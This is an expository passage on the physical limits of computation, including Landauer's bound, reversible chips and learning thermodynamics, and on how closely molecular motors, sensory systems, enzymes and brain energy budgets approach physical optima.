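The energy used to move a bit along a wire is a property of the wire, and no law of physics requires it. Moving a bit leaves the number of possible states unchanged, so the argument behind the Landauer limit gives no minimum. A marble rolling along a frictionless track could carry a bit any distance without releasing heat. Real signals use energy because they move through materials with resistance and have to arrive in time.

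An analog signal represents a number by its size, for example by how many electrons or ions carry it. If N carriers arrive independently at random, the count typically varies by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. Each extra bit of precision halves the error, which takes four times as many carriers. One carrier gives an error of 100%, so eight bits of precision need 4⁸ carriers, or about 65,000, and sixteen bits need more than 4 billion.

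A digital signal avoids this growth by sending each bit separately. Suppose each digital bit needs 1,000 carriers to be reliable. At four bits of precision, the analog signal needs 256 carriers and the digital one needs 4,000. At eight bits, the digital signal needs 8,000 carriers and the analog one needs eight times as many. Analog circuits can save a lot of energy on rough calculations, but they lose this advantage quickly as the required precision rises.

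### Computing without erasing

A gate that never merges two inputs into one output has no Landauer minimum. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

A computer made of such gates accumulates intermediate results, which it would eventually have to erase to make room. Bennett found a way to avoid this erasure. The computer computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value. This takes roughly twice as many steps and requires enough memory to hold the intermediate results.

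Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves energy if the computer will be reused. According to Open Philanthropy, he argues that reusing it requires erasing the old input and everything the machine stored along the way. But if a program has 100 input bits, a million intermediate bits and a 10-bit answer, Bennett's procedure clears the million intermediate bits without erasing them, so the objection applies only to the 110 input and answer bits.

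Wolpert's point does hold for the ultimate limit, however. The input determines all the intermediate bits, so they add no entropy to its 100 bits, and the general bound is no higher for an ordinary computer. But an ordinary chip erases each bit independently of the others, which can dissipate kT ln 2 a million times over. Running backwards is one way to use the connections between the bits.

The practical case for reversible computing rests on much larger amounts of energy. Charging a wire of resistance R and capacitance C to a voltage V usually loses ½CV². If the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t instead of jumping, the loss is about (RC/t)CV², according to Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*. When t is 100 times RC, this is about 2% of the usual loss. The charge can then flow back into the supply when the voltage falls, a technique called adiabatic switching.

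To recover the charge, the circuit has to connect the wire to a supply already at the same voltage, so it needs information about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. Without that information, it must discharge the wire abruptly. Thornton notes that erasing a bit in such a circuit therefore dissipates about CV² rather than kT ln 2. In present chips, energies on this scale are about a million times the Landauer limit, so avoiding erasure can save energy long before a chip gets near that limit.

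Slowing a circuit down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current all the time. Suppose a circuit loses 1 unit of energy to resistance and 0.01 to leakage when each step takes one nanosecond. At ten nanoseconds it loses 0.1 to each, a total of 0.2. At 100 nanoseconds the resistive loss falls to 0.01 but leakage rises to 1, so the total is 1.01, the same as at one nanosecond.

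Halving a chip's speed halves the energy per operation and cuts power to a quarter, until leakage dominates. Two chips at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for half the power, according to FirstPrinciples, a science website. This suits calculations that split into many parallel parts, including much of AI. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out the precise relation between heat and speed in 2022 and found that a reversible computer must still release some heat.

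### Reversible chips in 2026

Engineers have built adiabatic chips since the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that made test chips, many of which worked as expected, but none became a commercially useful system. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between steps. About as much power flows in and out of a reversible chip as through an ordinary one, so an inductor that wastes a tenth of it each cycle limits the saving to 90%, however good the logic is.

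To fix this, he proposes an inductor made of superconducting film, which has to be kept cold. He calculates that one layer would be enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer and already operates at about 4 kelvin, but that a leading AI processor would need hundreds of layers.

The most advanced working reversible chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. In a test in August 2025, it drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank of Vaire says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. DeBenedictis told the magazine that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

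Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle, so the chip recovered 29% of the energy in the adder and 44% in the capacitors. The adder figure agrees with the 30% saving.

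Ice River is far from being a processor. Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the company deliberately kept its logic simple, using shift registers and adders. Vaire also accepts that its approach needs more silicon and has a lower top speed. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

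Design tools are at an early stage too. Engineers lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. In August 2026 Thornton released a program that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and optimises them to use less energy. The program's energy estimates leave out losses in the power supply, which DeBenedictis considers the main problem.

A saving of 30% is tiny beside the factor of a million that separates ordinary switching from the Landauer limit. But Ice River shows that a chip can recover energy that conventional designs always lose. Nobody has yet built a machine that uses less than the limit per operation.

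### From single bits to whole computations

Landauer had only the physics of systems at or near equilibrium, but a running computer is far from equilibrium. Physicists have since developed stochastic thermodynamics, which describes how the probabilities of a small system's states change as outside forces drive it. In this theory, the energy a computation uses is kT times the drop in entropy, plus the extra heat from carrying out the process imperfectly.

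The distinction separates two kinds of reversibility that are often confused. A step is logically reversible if its output determines its input. A process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no entropy overall. Very slow erasure in the feedback trap destroys the input but creates almost no entropy, because the surroundings gain almost exactly as much as the memory loses. A NOT gate is logically reversible, but on an ordinary chip it still dissipates its signal energy as heat.

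In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) apply this theory to learning. They measure how many bits of information about the environment a system adds to its memory for each joule it uses. If the system reuses its memory and returns to the same overall entropy after each episode, it can learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 300 kelvin.

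The limit disappears if we don't count the energy needed to prepare blank memory. Given enough time, a reversible gate can copy any number of bits into blank memory while releasing as little heat as we like. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore insist on counting the energy of preparation. A similar question of what to count arises for any claim that a learner is efficient, because leaving out part of the system can make the learner look arbitrarily efficient.

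They also compare two language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger model, with a billion parameters, uses 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test, and the smaller one, with 410 million, uses 3.44. On a test of a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

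That is more than 10²¹ times below the theoretical limit, but the comparison means little. The saving depends on the length of the test, which Takahashi and Hayashi chose. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. The limit also applies to information stored in memory, whereas the example measures how much text that information helps to compress. Takahashi and Hayashi stress that the numbers depend on the benchmark and are useful only for comparing systems under the same conventions.

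### Why this gives no minimum for intelligence

Because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, a machine's power supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The least energy a task requires also depends on the fewest erasures needed to do it, and nobody knows that number for any interesting cognitive task.

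The general bound is of little help because it depends on how much information goes in and comes out, and hardly at all on how hard the problem is. In chess, for example, a position fits into fewer than 250 bits, so replacing it with the best move lowers the entropy by fewer than 250 bits. The minimum heat is therefore below 250 kT ln 2, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, however many moves ahead the player has to look. The minimum would be almost the same for a program that always moved the leftmost pawn that could move.

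A machine could approach that minimum only by running very slowly, storing all its intermediate work, and then undoing that work rather than erasing it. A player with limited time and memory has to erase more. How much more depends on the best possible method of choosing moves under those limits, and someone could always find a better method than those now known.

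## How near molecules and single cells come to physical limits

Some jobs in living cells, unlike choosing a chess move, are simple enough to have a known limit. A cell's performance can then be compared numerically with the best that physics allows. The Princeton physicist Bialek (2026) writes in *Optimization principles, revisited* that a claim of near-optimality needs an exact definition of the quantity that selection is supposed to maximise, a theory of what stops that quantity from growing without limit, and ideally a measurement to compare with the theoretical maximum.

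### Molecular motors

ATP synthase makes ATP with a rotary motor that can also run in reverse, using ATP to turn its shaft. By the second law of thermodynamics, the work it does can't exceed the free energy that the ATP releases. In 1998, researchers in Japan attached a long protein filament to the shaft and watched it turn in water. It turned a third of a circle for each ATP, and the drag on the filament implied a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres, which gives about 8.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of work per ATP. One ATP releases about 20 kT, or 8.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the efficiency is close to 100%, as Yudkowsky suggested. The exact figure is uncertain because the free energy ATP releases depends on the concentrations around it.

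Muscle is less efficient, turning at most about 40% of the energy in ATP into work, according to *The demon hidden behind life's ultra-energy-efficient information processing* (Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki, 2025). Its motor protein, myosin, jitters back and forth along a filament and grips firmly only when heat happens to carry it forward. To reach 40%, myosin needs a fluctuation of 8 kT. Only about one in e⁸, or 3,000, is that large. Each fluctuation takes 100 microseconds, so the average wait is 300 milliseconds, which matches the time myosin takes to use one ATP under load.

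By the same formula, a myosin that waited for fluctuations of 16 kT would be 80% efficient but would take about 15 minutes per ATP. So a motor that wastes 60% of its fuel could still lie on the Pareto frontier if speed counts as well as efficiency. But the calculation assumes the 40% efficiency of muscle rather than explaining it, and ATP synthase is much more efficient without such long waits.

### Writing proteins and copying DNA

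Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, treated protein synthesis as a computation that writes a string in an alphabet of 20 amino acids. If all 20 are equally common, choosing the right one lowers the entropy by k ln 20. The general form of the Landauer limit then gives a minimum of 3 kT, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A cell uses four ATP for each amino acid it adds, about 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 26 times the minimum. Copying DNA uses 12 ATP per letter, which is 165 times the minimum for choosing among four letters.

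These ratios depend on what the minimum includes. The minimum covers choosing the sequence but not gathering amino acids from the surrounding fluid. To allow roughly for this, Kempes and colleagues also calculated a minimum that treats every molecule in the pool as distinguishable. This raises the minimum 1.6-fold for proteins and about tenfold for DNA, so both processes use about 16 times the minimum energy. Neither calculation includes the energy needed for speed or accuracy.

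The ratio also gets worse for whole cells that have to replace many damaged proteins. Kempes and colleagues estimate that the smallest bacteria use more than ten times as much energy as the largest for each amino acid that goes towards growth.

A factor of 26 is far smaller than the factor of about a million for ordinary electronics, but selection isn't necessarily the reason. Kempes and colleagues point out that most chemical processes able to do the same job might be about as efficient. They also accept that evolution could have found a more efficient one.

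### Eyes that count photons

Bialek uses the insect's compound eye to show how a physical limit can predict a design. The eye has many small lenses, each of which supplies one point of the image. If lenses of width d cover a head of radius R, neighbouring lenses point in directions about d/R radians apart, so smaller lenses give a finer image. But light of wavelength λ spreads by an angle of about λ/d when it passes through a lens, so smaller lenses also blur the image more. The best compromise is where the two angles are equal, at d = √(λR). For green light and a head 1 millimetre in radius, this gives lenses about 22 micrometres wide.

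The physiologist Horace Barlow tested the formula on insects in a Cambridge museum and found that lens width rises with the square root of head size, as predicted. The prediction has no adjustable parameters and covers many species. It works best for large, slow insects that fly in bright sun, because insects that fly in dim light or turn sharply gain less from a fine image.

However, the formula gives the best design only for a compound eye, and other kinds of eye can be far better. A single lens 1 millimetre wide would blur light about 45 times less than one 22 micrometres wide. The insect eye therefore supports the middle claim for compound eyes but counts against the strong claim.

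Human eyes come close to a different limit. In the dark, single photons measurably affect what a person sees. The rods, the receptor cells for dim light, also produce signals when no light arrives, and this dark noise limits how reliably the retina can count photons. Suppose that 100 rods feed one cell, and that a photon's signal is four times as strong as one rod's typical noise. Adding the rods' outputs together would hide the signal, because the combined noise of 100 rods is ten times that of one. If each rod's signal must first pass a threshold, most of the noise is removed before the addition. Bialek reports that the retina's filters and thresholds match the rods' signals and noise so well that it would be very hard to do better.

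The rods set the limit here, so the result concerns how the rest of the retina uses their signals. It also doesn't account for energy. Photon-counting receptors are among the cells that use the most energy in the body, and Bialek says we have no idea how to weigh that energy use against the benefit of seeing in the dark.

Bialek and the biophysicist Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck showed blowflies a pattern that jumped by either 0.12° or 0.24°. The researchers could tell which jump had occurred about 75% of the time from a single interval between two pulses of one motion-sensitive nerve cell. The 0.12° difference between the jumps is only about a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors in the fly's eye.

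The random arrival of photons limits how small a shift the fly can detect. If N receptors with a blur of width φ view a pattern of contrast C, and each catches R photons a second for a time τ, the smallest detectable shift is about φ/√(NC²Rτ). In the experiment, C was 0.1, R was 10,000 and τ was 10 to 20 milliseconds, so C²Rτ was about 1. With 1,000 receptors, the limit is about 0.04°. A more careful calculation, using the receptors' measured noise, put the fly within a factor of two of the best possible performance for the first 30 milliseconds of the response.

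### How well *E. coli* senses chemicals

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It's too small to reliably compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time and delays the next tumble if they are rising.

In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a cell could measure the concentration of a chemical around it. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that they treated the cell as a sphere that counts the molecules reaching it by diffusion. Even a perfect counter makes random errors, which shrink if the molecules diffuse faster, the cell is larger or the count lasts longer. Berg and Purcell showed that a perfect counter could detect the change in concentration over a single run in a typical gradient. They concluded that the bacterium's machinery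 was nearly optimal, though they had not measured how well *E. coli* actually performs.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues made that measurement in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024). The signal that matters to a swimming cell is the proportional rate of change in concentration, which is faint by their figures. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of the amino acid aspartate reach the cell's receptors each second. If the concentration rises 2.7-fold over a centimetre, a cell swimming up the gradient at 12 micrometres a second meets an increase of about 0.14% in 1.2 seconds. The random error in counting molecules over that time is about 0.27%, so even a perfect counter would often be wrong about a single run.

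The experiment had three parts:

1. The researchers tracked swimming cells to find out how quickly the signal changes.
2. They held other cells still and raised and lowered the aspartate concentration in small steps. Two proteins in the cells' signalling pathway carried fluorescent tags that exchange energy when they are close together, a technique called FRET. The light from each cell therefore showed how active its pathway was.
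3. They kept the concentration constant and recorded how much the activity fluctuated anyway.

From these results, Mattingly and colleagues calculated how much information about the signal the pathway carries each second, and divided it by the amount available to a perfect counter. In shallow gradients, the highest ratio they measured was 1.4%. The ratio rose to about 10% in a steeper gradient, mainly because a perfect counter has little advantage over a poor one there. Slow fluctuations inside the cell, lasting around ten seconds, were much larger than the noise from the arrival of molecules. The method can't detect very fast fluctuations, so the researchers assumed these were as small as physics allows. The true ratio may be lower.

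They also questioned a 2019 claim that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about six of the limit. That analysis assumed that a cell makes a fresh estimate every 0.1 seconds, but the signal lasts for about 0.45 seconds, and a perfect counter would use all of that time. Precision rises with the cube of the time, so the analysis set the limit too low, and the gap is about 90 times wider than the original estimate.

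Drift is an unlikely reason for *E. coli*'s shortfall, given the large effective populations of bacteria. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several others:

- The cell has to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect many different chemicals, which weakens its response to any one of them.
- It packs its receptors into dense clusters, which may help to amplify weak signals but may also add noise. If counting molecules were the main difficulty, it would do better to spread them out.
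- Migrating groups of bacteria create steep gradients, in which a poor sensor is good enough.
- A better sensor may take more energy or material than it is worth.

Measurements on individual cells and mutants could help distinguish between these explanations. If some came much closer to the limit, the typical cell's poor performance would be due to competing needs or the resources needed to do better, not to an unavoidable constraint of its machinery.

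The shortfall also looks smaller when measured by swimming. In simulations described by Endres, an ideal cell had about 100 times as much information as a real one but climbed the gradient only a few times as fast. Earlier work by Mattingly's group found that *E. coli* climbs at close to the highest speed possible with the little information it has. Endres adds that cells may not need more, and that noise sometimes produces very long runs, which could help them explore patchy surroundings. Selection acts on how well a cell feeds and reproduces, so a cell that gets 1% of the information an ideal cell does isn't necessarily missing 99% of the possible benefit.

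### Rubisco and its trade-offs

Plants use the enzyme Rubisco to take carbon dioxide from the air and build it into sugars. Rubisco is slow, and it often reacts with oxygen instead. No theory gives a limit on how fast and accurate such an enzyme could be, so biologists have tried to infer the limit by comparing the Rubiscos of different species.

In *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity* (2006), Tcherkez, Andrews and Farquhar argued that Rubisco's faults follow from its chemistry. Carbon dioxide is featureless and hard to bind, so Rubisco has to distinguish it from oxygen partway through the reaction, by binding tightly to a form that already resembles the product. Tighter binding makes the enzyme more accurate but slows the next step. In the data they collected, the more accurate enzymes were slower, and the balance between speed and accuracy reflected the ratio of carbon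 dioxide to oxygen around each enzyme. They concluded that all Rubiscos may be nearly perfectly optimised.

More data weakened the argument. One supposed trade-off is that faster enzymes bind carbon dioxide less tightly. In *Large variation in the Rubisco kinetics of diatoms*, this relation explained 36% of the variation among plants and algae, but adding diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, reduced that to 1.3%. Treating each species as independent evidence can also exaggerate a trade-off, because closely related plants inherited similar enzymes. After correcting for this, *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* found that the strongest trade-off explained only 21–37% of the variation and the next strongest 9–19%.

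*Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation* suggests that the trade-off between speed and accuracy could also come from selection for an enzyme that is both stable and active. If so, engineers might have more room to improve the enzyme.

In 2019, Flamholz and colleagues found that the trade-off between speed and accuracy was weaker in their larger data set, but enzymes that handled carbon dioxide better still tended to handle oxygen better too, and the enzymes varied little overall. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants* adds that the enzymes of red algae and their relatives tend to be highly accurate with less loss of speed. If so, the Rubisco of green plants may be off the Pareto frontier.

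Still, nobody has found a very fast natural Rubisco. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* reports a test of about 500 variants, chosen to represent diversity that earlier work had missed, and attributes their slowness to a chemical compromise. These results make it unlikely that evolution has produced a much faster Rubisco. But all Rubiscos descend from a common ancestor, and living species contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the whole family could be near one local optimum.

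### Testing for optimality

The Rubisco dispute shows how a trait can look optimal because biologists inferred its constraints from the trait itself. Existing enzymes will lie on the frontier if the frontier is drawn through them. *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar habit in neuroscience, where researchers often adjust a constraint of unknown strength by hand until a theory's predictions look like the data, with no safeguard against overfitting.

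A high ratio can also be easy to achieve. Bialek and colleagues calculated how much information the eye's receptors would capture from natural scenes if they were arranged in a regular grid or scattered at random. Over a wide range of conditions, the random arrangement captured only a few per cent less. Finding that a retina captured 97% of the maximum would therefore not be evidence that selection had tuned the positions of its receptors. Bialek finds this partly encouraging, because such a broad optimum is easy to reach and tolerates a lot of variation.

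Młynarski and colleagues' test accounts for both problems. The researcher first writes down a utility U(θ), a formula for how well any setting of the system's parameters θ would serve a proposed goal. The researcher then assumes that the probability of each setting is proportional to exp(βU(θ)), where β measures the strength of optimisation. If β is 0, every setting within the feasible range is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best settings. The researcher then tests whether a β above 0 explains the data significantly better than a β of 0, and estimates any unknown constraint from the data at the same time, so that uncertainty about the constraint carries over into the result.

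When measurements are precise, the researcher can simply generate many random designs and check whether the real one has a higher utility than 95% of them. A separate score measures the degree of optimisation, from 0 for the average random design to 1 for the best possible one. For example, if random designs have an average utility of 20 and the best possible design has a utility of 100, a real system with a utility of 76 scores 0.7.

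| System | Proposed goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 cells in the visual cortex of macaques | Stay nearly silent for most natural images and respond strongly to a few | 0.69 |
| 117 cells in the retina of rats | Signal only what earlier light levels did not predict | 0.85 |
| 126 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* | Sit close to the muscles they connect to | Above 0.9 |

The averages can hide large differences between cells. In the visual cortex, 204 cells passed the 95% threshold and 46 failed. The largest group of cells scored 0.94, but another group of 20 scored about 0. Those cells may serve a different goal, or the population as a whole may work best when some cells perform below their individual best.

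A score also depends on which designs the researcher considers feasible, and it can't be read as an efficiency, because zero represents a random design and most random designs work badly. The choice of goal affects the score even more. Młynarski and colleagues tested the same rat cells against a second plausible goal, which was to convey the current light level as fully as possible, and found that the cells did worse than random designs would.

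## Energy, wiring and size in brains

Nobody can write a formula for how well a whole brain serves an animal, so the tests that Młynarski and colleagues ran on single cells can't be run on a whole brain. The resources a brain uses are easier to measure. Biologists know roughly how it uses energy and how much wire it contains, and in a few cases they also know how much lower those amounts could be.

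### The energy budget

A nerve cell signals by letting charged atoms, mostly sodium ions, flow in through its membrane. It then has to pump them out again, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions. Biologists can therefore calculate how much ATP a signal uses from the amount of sodium it lets in.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much energy signalling uses in rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. For a cell that fires four spikes a second (a spike is the electrical pulse that travels along an axon), signalling uses 3.29 billion ATP molecules a second, according to BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*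 (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) repeated the calculation after other researchers found that spikes in mammals let in much less sodium than the first budget assumed.

| Use of signalling energy in the cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents on the receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping cells at their resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
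| Releasing and recycling transmitter | about 6% | 9% |

The correction to the sodium figure accounts for nearly all of the difference. It lowers the estimated energy for spikes from 47 units to about 15 and the total from 100 to about 68, so everything else takes up a larger share. The shares may change again, because *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, suggests that these budgets underestimate the energy used to recycle the packets that hold transmitter.

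Cells also need energy for housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules. Howarth and colleagues assumed that this takes a quarter of the cortex's energy. Other estimates range from about a fifth, in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, to half for the whole brain. Assuming a quarter, the budget predicts that a gram of rat cortex uses 27 micromoles of ATP a minute. The measured rate is 33 to 50, so the budget accounts for 54% to 82% of it.

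*Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) measured the energy used for housekeeping by blocking one process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and recording how much less oxygen the slices used. Rebuilding the two main kinds of protein scaffolding inside cells took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, and making fats took 18%. The shares may be lower in adults, whose brains are no longer growing. Housekeeping is a problem for the middle claim because it has no theoretical minimum like the one for a spike, so a large part of the brain's energy use can't yet be compared with any optimum.

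Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports a review of brain scans in which the brains of people doing demanding tasks used only about 5% more energy than those of people at rest, or about 1 watt more for a 20-watt brain.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). They counted sending spikes and releasing transmitter as communication, and estimated that it uses 3.5 watts, compared with 0.1 watts for computation. This ratio depends heavily on the method. If we count the receiving currents and resting voltage in Howarth and colleagues' budget as computation, communication uses less than half as much energy as computation. Rats have shorter axons than people, but that can hardly explain a roughly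 80-fold difference. In both budgets, connecting cells to one another takes a lot of energy, whether it is used to send the signals or to receive them.

### Energy per synaptic event

The human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives about one spike a second, there are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by these rates gives between 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event, or roughly 70 million to 7 million times the Landauer limit.

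The true uncertainty is wider than this range, because the average firing rate might be well below or above one spike a second. The division also attributes all of the brain's energy use to synapses, but in Howarth and colleagues' budget they use only 44% of the cortex's energy once housekeeping is included. In addition, 20 watts is the rate at which the brain burns fuel, not the rate at which it uses ATP. According to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, about a fifth of the oxygen that mitochondria consume produces no ATP.

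The energy budget gives a second estimate from the bottom up. In Attwell and Laughlin's figures, receiving currents use about 1.1 billion ATP per cell per second, or 280 million per spike. If each spike reaches 8,000 synapses and a quarter of them release transmitter, each release uses about 140,000 ATP, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Averaged over all the synapses the spike reaches, including those that release nothing, the energy is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per synapse, which is 7 to 70 times lower than the estimate from total power. People who agree on every measurement could therefore give values for the energy of a synaptic event that differ more than tenfold.

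### Firing rarely

The simplest way to save energy is to send fewer spikes. Human cortical cells are larger than a rat's, and pumping back the ions that move because of one spike takes about 2.2 billion ATP molecules. The human cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute left for this work after housekeeping and maintaining resting voltages. That is enough for each of its 19 billion cells to spike about once every six seconds. At four spikes a second, the rate assumed for rats, spikes would need more than three times the cortex's entire energy supply. These figures use the older, higher estimate of sodium entry, so the sustainable rate is probably somewhat higher.

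A population of cells can convey a lot of information even when most of them are silent, because the signal depends on which cells fire. If 10 of 100 cells fire, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible patterns, which can carry about 44 bits. For illustration, the table assumes that every cell uses 1 unit of energy at rest and 10 more when it fires.

| Cells firing, out of 100 | Information | Energy | Bits per unit of energy |
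|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 bits | 110 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 44 bits | 200 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 58 bits | 250 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 96 bits | 600 | 0.16 |

A group of 100 cells conveys the most information when half of them fire, but this wastes energy. Having only one fire is also wasteful, since the other 99 still use energy at rest. Attwell and Laughlin made a similar argument from their measurements of energy use, and predicted that an economical brain would have at most 15% of its cells active at once.

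### Synapses that often fail

Many spikes that reach a synapse release no transmitter, and these failures use hardly any energy on the receiving side. If an average of 1,000 independent spikes arrive at a cell, their number typically varies by about 32, or 3.2%. If only a quarter of them cause a release, the cell receives an average of 250 signals, and that number varies by about 16, or 6.3%. The receiving side uses a quarter of the energy, and the count is half as precise. That precision may be good enough if the cell only has to fire or stay silent.

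But a cell with 250 reliable synapses would do just as well by this measure, without having to maintain the other 750. If failures are economical, they must bring some further benefit. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* proposes that they also help a network to learn new things without losing old ones. Its evidence comes from an artificial network that recognises objects in images. The study compares how much the network's output reveals about the object with the average strength of its synapses, used as a proxy for energy. Real synapses may also fail for less useful reasons, such as having too little room for many packets of transmitter.

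### Spikes close to their minimum

A membrane stores charge as a wire on a chip does. A square micrometre of membrane has a capacitance of about 10⁻¹⁴ farads, and a spike raises its voltage by about 0.1 volts, so at least around 6,200 sodium ions must enter. Pumping them out takes about 2,100 ATP molecules. An axon 0.3 micrometres wide and a millimetre long has 940 square micrometres of membrane, so each spike uses at least 2 million ATP molecules to travel that far.

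Real spikes use extra energy because their sodium and potassium currents overlap. Sodium flows in to raise the voltage, then potassium flows out to lower it. If the potassium channels open before the sodium channels have closed, the two currents partly cancel, and more sodium has to enter to reach the same peak. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* lists this overlap as one of three reasons why spikes use so much energy, along with the size of the voltage change and the large area of membrane that a spike crosses.

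Alan Hodgkin estimated in 1975 that the squid's giant axon lets in four times the minimum, and for decades biologists applied that figure to mammals too. In 2009 Henrik Alle and colleagues measured mossy fibres, which are thin axons in the rat's hippocampus, and found a ratio of only 1.3. Howarth and colleagues collected other values:

| Cell | Sodium entry, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Squid giant axon | 4 |
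| Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum | 2 |
| Mossy fibres of the hippocampus | 1.3 |
| Pyramidal cells, the main cells of the cortex | 1.24 |
| Granule cells, the smallest cells of the cerebellum (calculated) | 1.04 |

This is good evidence for the middle claim, because the minimum comes from the physics of capacitors and has nothing a biologist could adjust to fit the cells. The way the least efficient cells on the list are used may explain their inefficiency. A squid uses its giant axon for emergency escapes, so the axon fires rarely and wastes little energy over a lifetime. Purkinje cells fire about 50 times a second, and resetting that quickly may require some overlap.

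By the same figures, removing the remaining overlap from pyramidal cells would save about 4% of the cortex's signalling energy. In a human, that would be roughly 0.4% of the body's energy, about 70 times the drift barrier in the earlier illustration. If a single mutation could do this with no side effects, selection would probably have spread it long ago. But the ratio measures only the efficiency of charging a given membrane to a given voltage. It doesn't show whether the brain needs so much membrane, such tall spikes, or so many spikes.

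### Hungry mice see less precisely

If brains wasted a lot of energy, a hungry animal should be able to use less without losing any function. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the animals weighed 15% less than normal. They then recorded from cells in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice ate their fill shortly before each recording, so the results reflect long-term scarcity rather than passing hunger.

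Currents on the receiving side of synapses were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, and the energy needed to reverse them fell by the same proportion. The cells nevertheless fired just as often. Their membranes had 22% more electrical resistance, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to their firing threshold, so smaller inputs could still set off a spike.

The drawback was that random fluctuations could also make a cell fire. Cells in this part of the brain respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the hungry mice the range of angles that excited each cell was 32% wider. The mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and their leptin levels had fallen as they lost weight. Restoring leptin made the cells precise again.

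In these cells, greater precision takes more energy. The cells could use 29% less energy, but only with worse vision, as we would expect of a system on or near the Pareto frontier. This doesn't prove that the cells are there, because a system well inside the frontier can also lose precision when it saves energy. The leptin result suggests that the mouse's brain was responding to a hormonal signal to save energy, not simply running short of fuel.

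The effect also depends on sex. A follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), put females through the same weight loss. Energy use in the visual cortex fell by 12% in females and 24% in males, and selectivity for angles fell by 13% in females and 27% in males. Neither change in females was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. Leptin fell by 28% in females and 72% in males. The best trade-off between energy and precision may differ even between animals with almost the same genome, depending on what else their bodies can give up.

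### Short wires and short paths

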